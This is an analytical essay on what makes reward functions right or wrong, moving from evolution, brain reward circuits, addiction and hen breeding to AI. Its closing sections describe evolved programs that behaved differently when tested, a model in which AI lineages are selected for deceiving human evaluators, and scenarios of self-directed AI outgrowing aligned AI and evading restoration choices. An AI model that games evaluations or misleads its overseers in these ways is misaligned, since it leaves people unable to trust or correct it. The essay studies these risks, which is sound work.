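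In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, without outside intervention, simulated creatures changed their own reward functions as they learned and gave up a behaviour that they had at first found rewarding but that harmed them.

### Changing more than the reward

The formula varies the reward and keeps the rest of the agent fixed, whereas evolution can also change how an animal learns. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that a mutation may let information other than reward influence learning. If this helps, selection keeps it, and after many such changes the species relies much less on reward. The reward function that was best for the ancestor might then make little difference to its descendants.

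In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) question the assumption that an agent is something that maximises a single number. They look for a more biological account of adaptation, based partly on searching for novelty without a fixed goal. If they are right, ranking reward functions explains only part of what makes an animal well adapted. The ranking is still sound for agents that learn from a reward, including all those in the experiments above.

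*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that trying every candidate reward function, as the first experiments did, doesn't scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's life. Recent methods use language models to propose candidates. In *R²E* (2026), a language model combines parts of the two best reward functions so far into a new one. In *Habitats* (2026), a language model plans each new generation of reward functions after seeing how the last one performed and which agents survived. These searches use evolutionary terms such as parents, offspring and mutation, but people decided what counts as performing well.

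### Why the score should count

Sorg and colleagues remark that for natural agents, evolution "plays the role of agent-designer". This is true of the formula, which works the same way whether F is the number of worms a researcher wants an agent to eat or the number of young a bird leaves. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets the split between designer and agent in terms of a designer's preferences, and allows the designer to observe things the agent can't. The formula needs no such preferences because it takes F as given.

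So we can call the meal reward better than the offspring reward even if nobody designed the creature. We mean that the creature would have more offspring with the meal reward, and someone could check this. But the ranking holds when success is measured in offspring, the creature looks one day ahead, and harmful food is rare or absent. If any of these conditions changes, the ranking may change too.

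*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes three measures of fitness to use directly as rewards for simulated agents. One gives an agent credit at each step for every living relative, in proportion to how similar their genes are. Another rewards the amount of shared genetic material in the environment, and the third combines the two. Any of them could serve as F in the formula, which provides no way to choose among them.

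It also can't explain why a high score would be good. A biologist has a reason to use reproduction as the score, because it helps explain why some reward functions became common, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to want the creature to reproduce. Suppose a farmer who sells the young and a pest controller who wants as few of them as possible both study the creature where its food is harmless. They agree that the meal reward leads to 2 offspring and the offspring reward to 1.5. The farmer ranks the meal reward first and the pest controller ranks it last, though neither has made a mathematical mistake.

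## By what standard can a brain's reward signals be wrong?

The farmer and the pest controller judge the creature's reward function by their own purposes, because the creature has no view of it. People, however, have views about what their brains reward. A smoker, for example, may wish cigarettes had no appeal. But nobody is born wanting cigarettes, so this wish is partly about something the smoker has learned to want. To judge the innate reward signals, we first have to separate them from the desires people learn through them.

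### Innate signals and the learning they steer

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the striatum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience, as a neural network's do during training. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify more or less directly. Some of these circuits run reflexes such as goosebumps, and others send the reward signals that train the rest of the brain. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status partly because their steering circuits reward different things, although their cortexes learn in much the same way.

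Adam Marblestone, who has argued since 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, defends Byrnes's division in an essay for Asterisk. He says the steering circuits reward things like food, warmth, play and exploration because rewards for survival or reproduction would come too late. The offspring reward had the same problem for the creature that looked one day ahead.

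Fixed circuits can't recognise most of what people care about. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. His hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist, and his genes couldn't specify in advance which brain cells would come to represent one. Byrnes proposes that the brain also contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering circuits are about to do. For example, tickling, which is slightly alarming but safe, makes a baby laugh. An assessor that learns to predict this laughter from the baby's wider experience could later respond to a joke, and the steering circuits could then react to its prediction.

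Recent atlases of the mouse brain show that the greatest variety of neuron types is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, not in the cortex. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) explains this using Byrnes's division: a learning system can grow by repeating the same units, whereas each innate drive needs its own parts. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. It also credits Byrnes with the idea of the two subsystems, so it isn't an independent check on his theory. Regions that control breathing and swallowing might also need many cell types even if they didn't train the cortex.

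Chen and Macosko cite more direct evidence from studies in which stimulating specific groups of cells in these regions produced thirst, itching or nausea in rodents. Marblestone adds the case of young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor. The birds have to learn the tutor's song, but their tendency to treat a match as a reward seems to be innate.

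Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" and says the proposals about Thought Assessors still lack a full biological account. But we can ask whether innate reward signals are right or wrong without settling those details, as long as the brain has such signals.

### Rats that wanted salt for the first time

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed how quickly an innate signal can overrule what an animal has learned. Robinson and Berridge fitted twelve rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. Whenever a metal lever slid out of the wall, a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea followed. A lever on the opposite wall preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. After at least 50 rounds of training, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt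 lever. Some pressed themselves against the far wall to avoid it.

The rats had never been short of salt. Robinson and Berridge injected them with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of a severe sodium shortage, and the next day presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it at once, then sniffed and nibbled it. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the third one. They couldn't have learned that salt would now taste good, because they hadn't tasted it in this state. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever had lost most of its appeal.

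Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula, which in simplified notation is

V = r + log κ + γV′

Here V is how much the animal wants what the cue predicts, and r is the value it has learned from experience. κ represents the current state of the brain and body, and γV′ is the value of whatever comes later, reduced for the delay. Suppose nothing of value comes later and r is −2. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so V is −2 and the rat stays away. If the shortage raises κ to 100, its logarithm is about 4.6 and V becomes 2.6, even though what the rat has learned hasn't changed. Because the sugar lever didn't become more attractive, κ must have risen for salt in particular, and the formula doesn't explain how.

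Byrnes suggests an explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), which replaces his earlier post *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. He proposes that the lever makes the rat's brain predict salt whether or not the rat needs any, and that an innate circuit responds to this prediction differently when sodium is low. Dopamine neurons also respond to salt according to need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt reduced their activity below its resting level in normal rats, but produced bigger peaks than sugar had in rats short of sodium.

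Animals don't always adjust so readily. Byrnes contrasts the salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. Later, when the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes thinks the delay matters. The salt lever was out for only eight seconds before the squirt, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a flap and open it before they could drink. If so, the innate circuit never received a prediction that water was coming, and the rats' learned wants didn't match what their brains would have rewarded. In Byrnes's terms this is a failure of inner alignment, and we can identify it without judging whether the innate circuit is good.

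A natural answer is that the circuit is good if it rewards what the body needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite in roughly this way. The body has a set point for sodium, and drinking salt water is rewarding if it brings the level closer to that point. In a simple version with a set point of 10, a rat at 6 that takes in 3 units gets a reward of 3, because its distance from the set point falls from 4 to 1. If it takes in the same amount starting at 10, its reward is −3.

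The model explains why the same salt can be good or bad for a rat, but it takes the set point as given. If a rat's set point were high enough to damage its kidneys, reaching that set point would still be rewarding under the model. Calling the set point wrong requires another standard, such as the rat's health or fitness.

### Refusing direct stimulation

Turner thinks we can compare people with their reward signals without first deciding what the signals are for. If surgeons could implant an electrode to stimulate people's reward circuits as strongly as possible for the rest of their lives, many people would refuse. Turner argues that anyone who refuses isn't trying to achieve the objective those circuits encode, and so is inner misaligned with them.

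In a reply to Turner, Joe Collman found it strange to speak of misalignment with "an objective nothing and nobody was aiming for". He asked what defines the intended goal when the system is a person. Engineers design a reinforcement learning system to steer towards a high total reward, but evolution kept the reward signals that raised our ancestors' fitness given how those ancestors responded to them, which wasn't by maximising them. Collman concluded that if people don't maximise something in the brain, we should stop treating it as the equivalent of an artificial agent's reward rather than call the people misaligned.

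Turner replied that it is enough that the brain has a criterion that grades behaviour and reinforces some of it. He didn't think it mattered that the brain has several reward signals instead of one number. If it did, engineers could eliminate inner misalignment by splitting a reward into parts, which he considered absurd. He also pointed out that artificial agents don't necessarily try to maximise their rewards either.

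Collman then proposed that the objective encoded by the brain's signals is whatever behaviour they tend to produce. Turner answered with the example of a circuit that responds to sugar when a person is hungry. Someone who had only ever eaten lollipops would learn to like lollipops, and someone who had only eaten chocolate would learn to like chocolate. On Collman's proposal, the same circuit would encode a different objective in each person. Turner thought that in both people it encoded the objective of maximising its own activity. They didn't reach agreement.

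Turner's argument does show that we can compare what a person's brain reinforces with what the person pursues. The two may differ even though nobody designed either. Collman's proposal would make this comparison almost pointless, because whatever the reward signals led someone to do would count as their objective.

But Turner doesn't establish that a person's behaviour should be judged by whether it maximises the signal. Someone who accepted the electrode and starved to death while enjoying it would do very well by that measure. Selection didn't keep reward signals because they led people to starve, so the person who refuses the electrode may be using them much as successful ancestors did. Collman's objection is right about this. Two people could agree that a person and the signal are mismatched and still disagree about which should change.

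### Addiction by four standards

In addiction the mismatch is often reversed, and the signals push people towards something they would rather avoid. Robinson and Berridge think their salt experiment helps to explain this. If a change in the brain can make rats seek out a cue they had learned to avoid, a similar change could produce far stronger cravings when the cue was already pleasant. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* tests the idea with amphetamine, which in its formula increases the wanting triggered by a sugar cue, just as sodium shortage does for a salt cue. Unlike sodium shortage, however, a drug can intensify wanting when the body needs nothing.

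The selected function of innate reward signals is, roughly, to steer an animal towards things like food and water. Whether addiction is a malfunction depends on what has happened in the brain. At first, a drug may simply trigger a healthy circuit, much as a pellet can trigger a frog's tongue strike. After long use, the circuit may have changed so much that cues for the drug produce overwhelming cravings and food hardly appeals, which would be a malfunction.

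Addiction can be described as a malfunction or as a mismatch. Marblestone lists it among the conditions in which the brain's evaluation machinery gets stuck or miscalibrated, which sounds like a malfunction. Chen and Macosko emphasise the mismatch between old drives and new products that are unusually good at triggering them. Both descriptions may apply to the same person at different stages. If Garson is right that learning can give the reward system a new function, pursuing cocaine, the system could also be failing at one function while performing another.

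How harmful an addiction is by the standard of present fitness depends largely on when it does its damage. Someone who becomes addicted to opioids at eighteen and dies at twenty may leave no children, while someone who smokes from eighteen may raise three children and die of lung cancer at sixty-five. The smoker's fitness may have suffered little, apart from any help they would have given grandchildren. An addiction that made someone more careless about contraception could even increase their number of children, but nobody would consider that a reason to leave it untreated.

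The third standard, welfare, is closer to what most people have in mind when they call addiction bad. The smoker loses perhaps fifteen years of life. But the drug also brings pleasure or relief, so its effect on welfare isn't always simple to judge. Berridge and Aldridge distinguish between decision utility, which is how strongly something attracts a person at the moment of choice, and experienced utility, which is how good it turns out to be. In their view, a craving can raise the first without raising the second, so someone may want a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before. This seems a good reason to reject the theory that welfare consists in getting whatever one wants most at the time, since that theory implies that such a person is doing well when they get the drug.

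The last standard is the person's own considered wishes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates the craving and tries to resist it, while the other is glad to have it and would restore it if it faded. By this standard, the first addict's reward signals are wrong and the second's aren't, even if the drug does both the same harm.

This standard has a weakness like that of the traffic system that could change its users' preferences. An addict's judgement may be a product of the addiction. A person in withdrawal may sincerely say that the drug is worth all the harm it does, and say the opposite a week later. Asking at a calmer moment helps, but someone has to decide which moments count as calm, and the reward signals have shaped the person's outlook at all of them.

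A taste for sugar is a different case, because it can harm someone's health while working as selected and barely reducing their fitness. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* points out that food is more pleasant when we are hungry, so the signal still responds to the body's state. But the pleasure doesn't fall enough after dinner to stop people from wanting dessert. Selection may never have favoured a sharper fall, since our ancestors would seldom have had the chance to overeat.

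People's considered wishes about sugar are usually milder than an unwilling addict's wishes about a drug. Someone with diabetes might want the taste to be weaker, but few people would want to lose it altogether. They would change the signal's strength, but they don't regard it as a mistake in the way they might regard a craving for heroin.

Chen and Macosko compare eating refined sugar to the boat-racing program that circled to collect points. They say such failures occur when a reward function is "misaligned with reality or the designer's true intent". The boat program's reward conflicted with its designers' intent, because they wanted it to finish the race. A taste for sugar has no designer, so it could only be misaligned with reality, but nothing in reality requires people to eat well. The comparison works only if people's own interests or wishes take the place of the designer's intent.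 For example, a taste for sugar can conflict with a person's wish to be healthy.

### What psychiatrists count as a disorder

Psychiatrists have to decide when an unwelcome desire is a disorder. On Wakefield's harmful dysfunction account, a condition is a disorder only if some mechanism in the person fails to perform the function it was naturally selected for, and this failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. The first requirement is meant to be factual, while the second is a value judgement.

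Wakefield requires both dysfunction and harm because either one alone would count too much as disorder. Without the harm requirement, the man who never feels jealous could count as ill. Requiring dysfunction rules out claims like that of the American physician Samuel Cartwright, who said in 1851 that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness he called drapetomania. Slaveholders considered running away harmful, but nothing had failed in the minds of people who wanted to be free. Wakefield's account therefore explains why Cartwright was wrong, whatever his society thought.

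Wakefield's account separates overeating sugar from at least some addictions. If a taste for sugar is doing what it was selected to do, someone who eats too much of it has a harmful desire, but that alone doesn't make it a disorder. A person whose reward system has stopped responding to anything but heroin does have a disorder. Critics such as Dominic Murphy and Robert Woolfolk reject this way of telling them apart. They argue that a mechanism can cause a mental disorder while doing just what it evolved to do, because it is operating in circumstances it didn't evolve for. If some addictions are of this kind, Wakefield would have to say that people with them aren't disordered, though they might suffer as much as people with other addictions and benefit from the same treatment.

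Scott Lilienfeld and Lori Marino raise a different problem, arguing that many mental abilities are by-products of selection and were never selected for their own effects. Reading is an example, since writing is only a few thousand years old. A child with good teaching and normal intelligence who can't learn to read seems to have a disorder, but reading has no selected function that could have failed. Wakefield can reply that some older mechanism that reading relies on, such as one for processing speech, must have failed. That may often be true, but the diagnosis then depends on evolutionary history that psychiatrists rarely know.

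The first criticism is less damaging if we don't use the word "disorder" to decide who deserves help. Doctors treat the pain of childbirth, although nothing has malfunctioned. Wakefield's account is useful for asking whether something inside a person has broken, but a person can have good reason to change a reward signal that hasn't broken.

*Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* (Huys and colleagues, 2015) sorts the failures differently. It starts from mathematical models of good decisions, in which a person has a problem to solve, a way of solving it and past experience to draw on. It identifies a class of failure for each of these three parts. People may frame the problem wrongly, use faulty mental processes to solve it, or draw on experience that gave them misleading data.

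Three people who keep drinking too much could each illustrate one of these. The first values drink above everything and is very good at getting it, so she is solving the wrong problem well. The second wants to be healthy but never thinks further ahead than the evening, so he is solving the right problem badly. The third grew up among people who often died young from causes unrelated to drinking, and reasonably learned not to plan for old age. Her aims and reasoning may be sound, but her experience is a poor guide now that she lives somewhere safer. Although all three drink the same amount, different treatments might help them.

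We can't always tell from the models which problem is the right one. Suppose a drink tonight is worth 10 to someone, and good health in thirty days is worth 30. If each day's delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, health is now worth 30 × 0.9³⁰, or about 1.3, and the person drinks. If each day's delay reduces it by only a hundredth, health is worth about 22 and the person doesn't. The steeper reduction could be a fault in how this person solves the problem or part of what they want, and the calculation is the same in both cases. If it is part of what they want, drinking is the correct solution.

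Some work in this field describes a psychiatric disorder as a failure to obtain reward in the best way. By that definition alone, someone who pursues heroin efficiently might not be ill, because heroin is what their brain rewards most. To say that this person is solving the *wrong* problem, a psychiatrist needs a standard outside the reward signals, such as the person's health or what they say they want from life. Such a standard is often easy to find, for example when a patient comes to a clinic asking for help with a craving.

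### When developers borrow the brain's design

Byrnes studies the brain because he expects that future AI systems may have a similar division between a learning part and a steering part. In *The technical alignment problem*, he adapts his diagram of the brain's two subsystems to AI by adding a small green face, which stands for the designer's intentions. His definition of outer alignment depends on those intentions, which might come from one programmer's idea, a specification agreed by a team, or even a 700-page book on what it means for an AI to act ethically.

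Byrnes defines alignment by the designers' intentions because programmers can choose an AI's rewards. They could write a reward for increasing a company's bank balance, which is unlike anything an animal's brain rewards, and nothing in the design of a brain would show that this was a mistake. Byrnes deliberately doesn't require the designers' intentions to be good. He says that an AI aligned in his sense wouldn't plot to take over the world unless its designers were maniacs who wanted it to.

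Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems may be hard to align partly because they lack the many opposing drives that evolution gave to brains. If developers therefore tried to copy human drives instead of inventing new ones, they would have to decide whose to copy. Byrnes observes that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, though they can understand the world perfectly well. A developer would have an excellent reason to copy a kind person's reward signals rather than a sociopath's, but that reason would not come from either person's brain.

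Byrnes also borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander. Aliens arrive and prove that they created us. They say they meant us to eat our children, and they have come to insert the gene they left out by mistake. Byrnes uses the story to argue that an AI could likewise understand what its designers intended without wanting it. Humans in the story do have a designer, and by the designer's intentions our love for our children is a fault in our reward signals, but most parents would still refuse the gene.

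## What changes when people set the criterion but selection does the building?

Animal breeders are real designers who work through selection, unlike the aliens who claim to have created us and Byrnes's demigod Ev, who are imaginary. A breeder has a purpose for the flock and chooses which birds will have offspring, but the differences among the chicks come from heredity and mutation, as they do in the wild. Comparing breeding with natural selection therefore helps show what a designer's purpose adds.

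### Hens that share a cage

A farmer who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains why this can leave the farmer with fewer eggs in total. The most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, and they peck and cannibalise the others. Their daughters may inherit the aggression along with the high output.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested a different selection rule. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he caged each family of hens with the same father together, then either bred from the whole family or rejected it. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs laid per hundred days of life rose from 52 to 68. Together, these changes raised the yearly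 number of eggs per hen originally caged from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which Muir found surprising.

Muir also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where no other hen could attack them. Mortality in that line was 9.1% in the sixth generation, so the selected hens were about as safe in groups as unselected hens were alone. He suggests that farmers might no longer need to trim the selected hens' beaks, a painful way to limit damage from pecking.

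This experiment didn't compare selecting groups with selecting individuals, but Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a comparison that comes closer. It included a commercial line from the same original stock, which breeders had continued to select for output in single-bird cages. The commercial hens laid more eggs than Muir's in single cages but fewer in cages of twelve, where the birds had untrimmed beaks and full light. In the cages of twelve, 89% of the commercial hens had died by the age of 58 weeks, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 20% of Muir's. In a companion study of the three stocks' behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996) never mixed stocks in a cage, so the commercial hens lived only with their own line.

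The commercial breeders had used different cages as well as a different rule, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the deaths. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) ran a more controlled test, reported in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. They bred quail for weight at 43 days, with sixteen birds to a cage and the same statistical method throughout. In one treatment the cagemates were relatives, and in the other they came from different families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the quail caged with relatives and by 0.13 grams in the others. Mortality was also lower among the quail caged with relatives, at 6.6% compared with 8.5%.

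One way to see why company matters is to write a bird's score as

score = own output + g × total output of its cagemates

where g is the weight the breeder gives to the others. At g = 0 only the individual counts, and at g = 1 the score is the output of the whole cage. Suppose an aggressive hen lays 300 eggs while her eight cagemates lay 100 each, and a peaceful hen lays 200 while hers also lay 200 each. The aggressive hen wins by 300 to 200 at g = 0, but the peaceful hen wins by 1,800 to 1,100 at g = 1. They tie when g is one eighth, so even a small weight on the group can change which hen the farmer should breed from. Caging relatives together has a similar effect. A quail that injures its neighbours then injures its own family, and the family's poor results lower the estimate of what its genes are worth.

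A bird's small effects on each of its neighbours can add up. Muir and colleagues estimated the genetic variance in a quail's effect on its own weight at 24.6, and in its effect on any one cagemate's weight at only 1.04. But each quail had 15 cagemates, and repeating the same effect 15 times multiplies its variance by 15², to 234. Genetic differences between birds therefore affected the total weight of the cage far more through the birds' neighbours than through the birds themselves. Selecting whole families also leaves fewer families to breed, which increases inbreeding and slows later improvement.

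Breeding from the best individual layers is therefore a bad rule for someone who wants as many eggs as possible from shared cages and doesn't want to trim beaks. Commercial producers do trim beaks and dim the lights to control pecking, so the rule may work well enough for them. If aggressive wild hens outbred their neighbours until most of the flock died, their spread would resemble that of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, but nobody would have chosen a bad rule.

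The breeder's purpose makes the rule a mistake, but the harm to the birds doesn't depend on that purpose, since the pecking would hurt the wild hens just as much. Correcting the mistake doesn't guarantee hens a good life. Muir's hens survive in shared cages, but a conventional cage still gives a hen too little room to dust-bathe or nest.

### Simulated creatures

Programmers can state a criterion more exactly than breeders can, because they write it as code. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. He hoped they would learn to walk or crawl, and scored them by how fast they moved across the ground. Some populations evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, which made them fast for the length of the test. Sims prevented this by letting each creature collapse before he started measuring.

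Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues retell this case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' stories. In another story, researchers wanted creatures that could jump. They first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into towers that stood still. They then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, and evolution produced a long pole with a heavy top, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. The second rule closed the first loophole but opened another that the researchers hadn't seen. Selection among bodies played the role here that practice played for the office robot.

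A third story involves less human control. Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves, so the fastest copiers spread without anyone scoring them. In one experiment, he tried to stop the copying rate from rising by testing each new mutant in a separate environment and deleting it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The rates levelled off for a while and then rose again. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He had written a rule to delete fast copiers, but selection now favoured programs that copied fast outside the test and not inside it. This happened without any program needing to intend to deceive.

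Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, calls evolved programs "a less clear situation". Their ultimate goal is arguably to persist, but people have built environments in which the programs persist by solving somebody's problem. A program can fit both descriptions. Sims's tall creatures persisted because they scored well, but the only reason to call the score wrong is that Sims wrote it to get creatures that could walk.

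### AI systems that design their successors

Hens and Sims's creatures do not plan their offspring. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. Its results are theorems about a simplified model, not observations of real systems.

In the model, program m designs program n as its successor with probability Qₙₘ. The fitness of program m, written fₘ, is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. If yₘ(t) is the quantity of program m in generation t, then

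yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ(t)

where Σₘ means adding up over all the possible parents. This is the earlier selection equation with a step added for redesign, and without the division that turns quantities into shares. People control f, but Q depends only on how the programs work. Successors may have little in common with their parents, and no line ever returns to an earlier design.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Suppose there is only one program, and it designs a slightly worse one, which designs a worse one still. People can't stop the decline by moving resources to a better program, because there isn't one.

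The fittest program at the start may not have the most descendants later. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit, A's line grows to three units and stays there. B's line has one unit after the first generation, two after the second and four after the third, and it keeps doubling. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its "lineage exponent", which here is 1 for A and 2 for B. People who care about later generations will choose the wrong program in this example if they look only at current fitness.

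His main theorem also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and makes only copies of itself. Under these assumptions, mean fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach. The locked copies act as backups. Once a program with a fitness of 2 has appeared, its locked copies double in every generation, even if all its redesigned successors fail. A locked line with a fitness of 1.5 grows more slowly, so its size relative to the first line falls by a factor of about 18 over ten generations.

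Whether this is good for people depends on what they reward. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading the people who evaluate the programs. The two parts evolve independently, and under the assumptions of the main theorem, both approach their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 4, a perfectly capable and honest program has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable but maximally deceptive one has 14. If both copy themselves faithfully, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation, or about 29 over ten generations.

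The evaluators in this example want to reward usefulness and think they are doing so, but they actually select for usefulness plus success at misleading them. This criterion is wrong by their own purpose, like the rule that rewarded the office robot for each item, but here the systems under selection helped create the mismatch.

Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement. He accepts that programs might still exploit such tests, but argues that using them would remove the selection pressure to deceive human evaluators. Ofria's experiment is a reason for caution, because his test was automatic and the programs still evolved to behave differently in it. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems, and programs that adjust their designs to what people or other systems are doing. It also treats capability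 and deception as independent, although a more capable system might be better at deceiving people.

### When selection favours serving people

Two further models, both from November 2026, concern when selection would favour AI systems that behave well towards people. In *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), each copy of an agent either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. A single copy is most likely to reproduce if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The line grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although a copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the time.

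An agent can learn such proportions by counting which choices earn rewards. When the rewards reflect people's judgements, Brennan and colleagues call this process "socialization", and they show that later training can undo it. Suppose people have rewarded conduct 90 times and the task 10 times, and the agent chooses in those proportions. Developers then train it in an environment that rewards only the task. After 20 more rewards it chooses the task 25% of the time, and after 80 it chooses it half the time. If it had earlier received ten times as many rewards in the same proportions, it would need 800 more to reach half. An agent that remembered only its last 100 rewards would reach half after about 45, however many it had received before.

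Such an agent learns whatever its surroundings reward, so it can learn bad habits from a manipulated environment as effectively as it learns good ones from a good environment. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, but they don't claim that deployed language models work by the same mechanisms.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, call an AI system aligned if it uses some of its resources to serve people, and self-directed if it uses them all to replicate itself. In their model, helping people isn't enough to make aligned systems spread. If people become better off and then support all AI systems equally, the self-directed ones get the same support without using any resources to help. Aligned systems need an advantage that self-directed ones don't share, and they can get one if people choose which copies to restore after a failure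 that hits many at once.

In an example with invented numbers, aligned copies double and self-directed copies triple in a normal year. One year in five, a shared failure shuts everything down, and people restore only the aligned copies. If a is the aligned share of a line of copies, the line's size is multiplied by 3 − a in a normal year and by a in a failure year. Its long-run growth is highest when a is 60%, at about 82% a year. A wholly aligned line grows by about 74% a year, while a wholly self-directed one dies out in the first failure.

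Suppose some self-directed copies also come back after a failure, either because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves. If more than about 43% of them come back, the line grows fastest with no aligned copies. Lo and Zhao find such thresholds both for how accurately people choose what to restore and for how well AI systems can recover without human help.

People's choices may also become less accurate. Checking how AI systems behave takes effort, and people who don't do it can still share the benefits, so selection among people can favour those who leave it to others. Even if selection still favours some alignment, it may be too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao also find that when evaluation is imperfect, heavy penalties for self-directed behaviour can favour systems that only appear to comply.

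### Designed goals and persistence

In these models, people gradually lose their influence over the criterion. Menezes argues that if they lost it completely, the remaining systems would have a different kind of goal. An evolved system has only an implicit utility function, which Menezes says can always be reduced to persistence, whereas a designed system has an explicit one chosen by its creator.

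Menezes illustrates the difference with a puzzle in which eight numbered tiles slide around a grid of nine cells. A designed system gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one for each move, so a solution in two moves scores 98. If the system is clever enough to rewrite its own scoring rule, it can give every arrangement an infinite score. He thinks this is always the best move, and that the system will then do nothing more. An evolving population, by contrast, is under pressure to persist.

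The argument works for a system that seeks a high number by any means. A system that judges the rewrite by its *present* rule would give it a low score, because the tiles would still be out of order. People who refuse an electrode in their reward circuits seem to judge the offer the same way, by what they want now.

Menezes also goes too far in describing persistence as a goal of evolved systems, even as he admits that it is "almost tautological" that successful replicators continue to replicate. Organisms needn't want what helps their variant spread. Men, for example, lack interest in sperm donation, though it could spread their genes. Selection also doesn't always help a type of organism persist, since aggressive hens can spread through a flock that is dying.

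A score that a person wrote and persistence are different kinds of criteria, because a score like Sims's can fail to capture what its author wanted, while persistence has no author. But the same system can be subject to both. Ofria's programs evolved under a score that a person wrote and also came to persist in ways that the person didn't foresee.

### When nobody sets the criterion

At the start of Harris's story, people decide which AI systems get computing power, and their decisions can fail to serve their own purposes. Once the systems can mislead them, people only partly set the criterion. If the systems later got computing power without any human decision, the criterion would be whatever let them get it. No person would have written that objective, so it couldn't be outer misaligned with what its author wanted.

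The people who allowed this to happen could still have made a mistake. Suppose a government lifts its restrictions on AI systems because it expects them to keep serving the public, but they stop. No one chose the criterion that then shapes the systems, but the government chose to lift the restrictions, and that decision failed to achieve what the government intended.

AI systems might also become designers. Harris doesn't attribute intentions to his programs, and his theorems don't depend on them. But if a system built a successor for a purpose of its own, the successor's objective could be wrong relative to that purpose, whether or not it was good for people.

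Losing an objective's designer is different from losing the people it affects. In one of Lo and Zhao's scenarios, AI systems stop depending on people, alignment disappears, and the human population eventually dies out. This could happen without any designer's plan failing, and it would still be terrible for the people alive at the time. Conversely, a system might faithfully carry out its designers' written aims long after every human had died, with no people left for it to help or harm.
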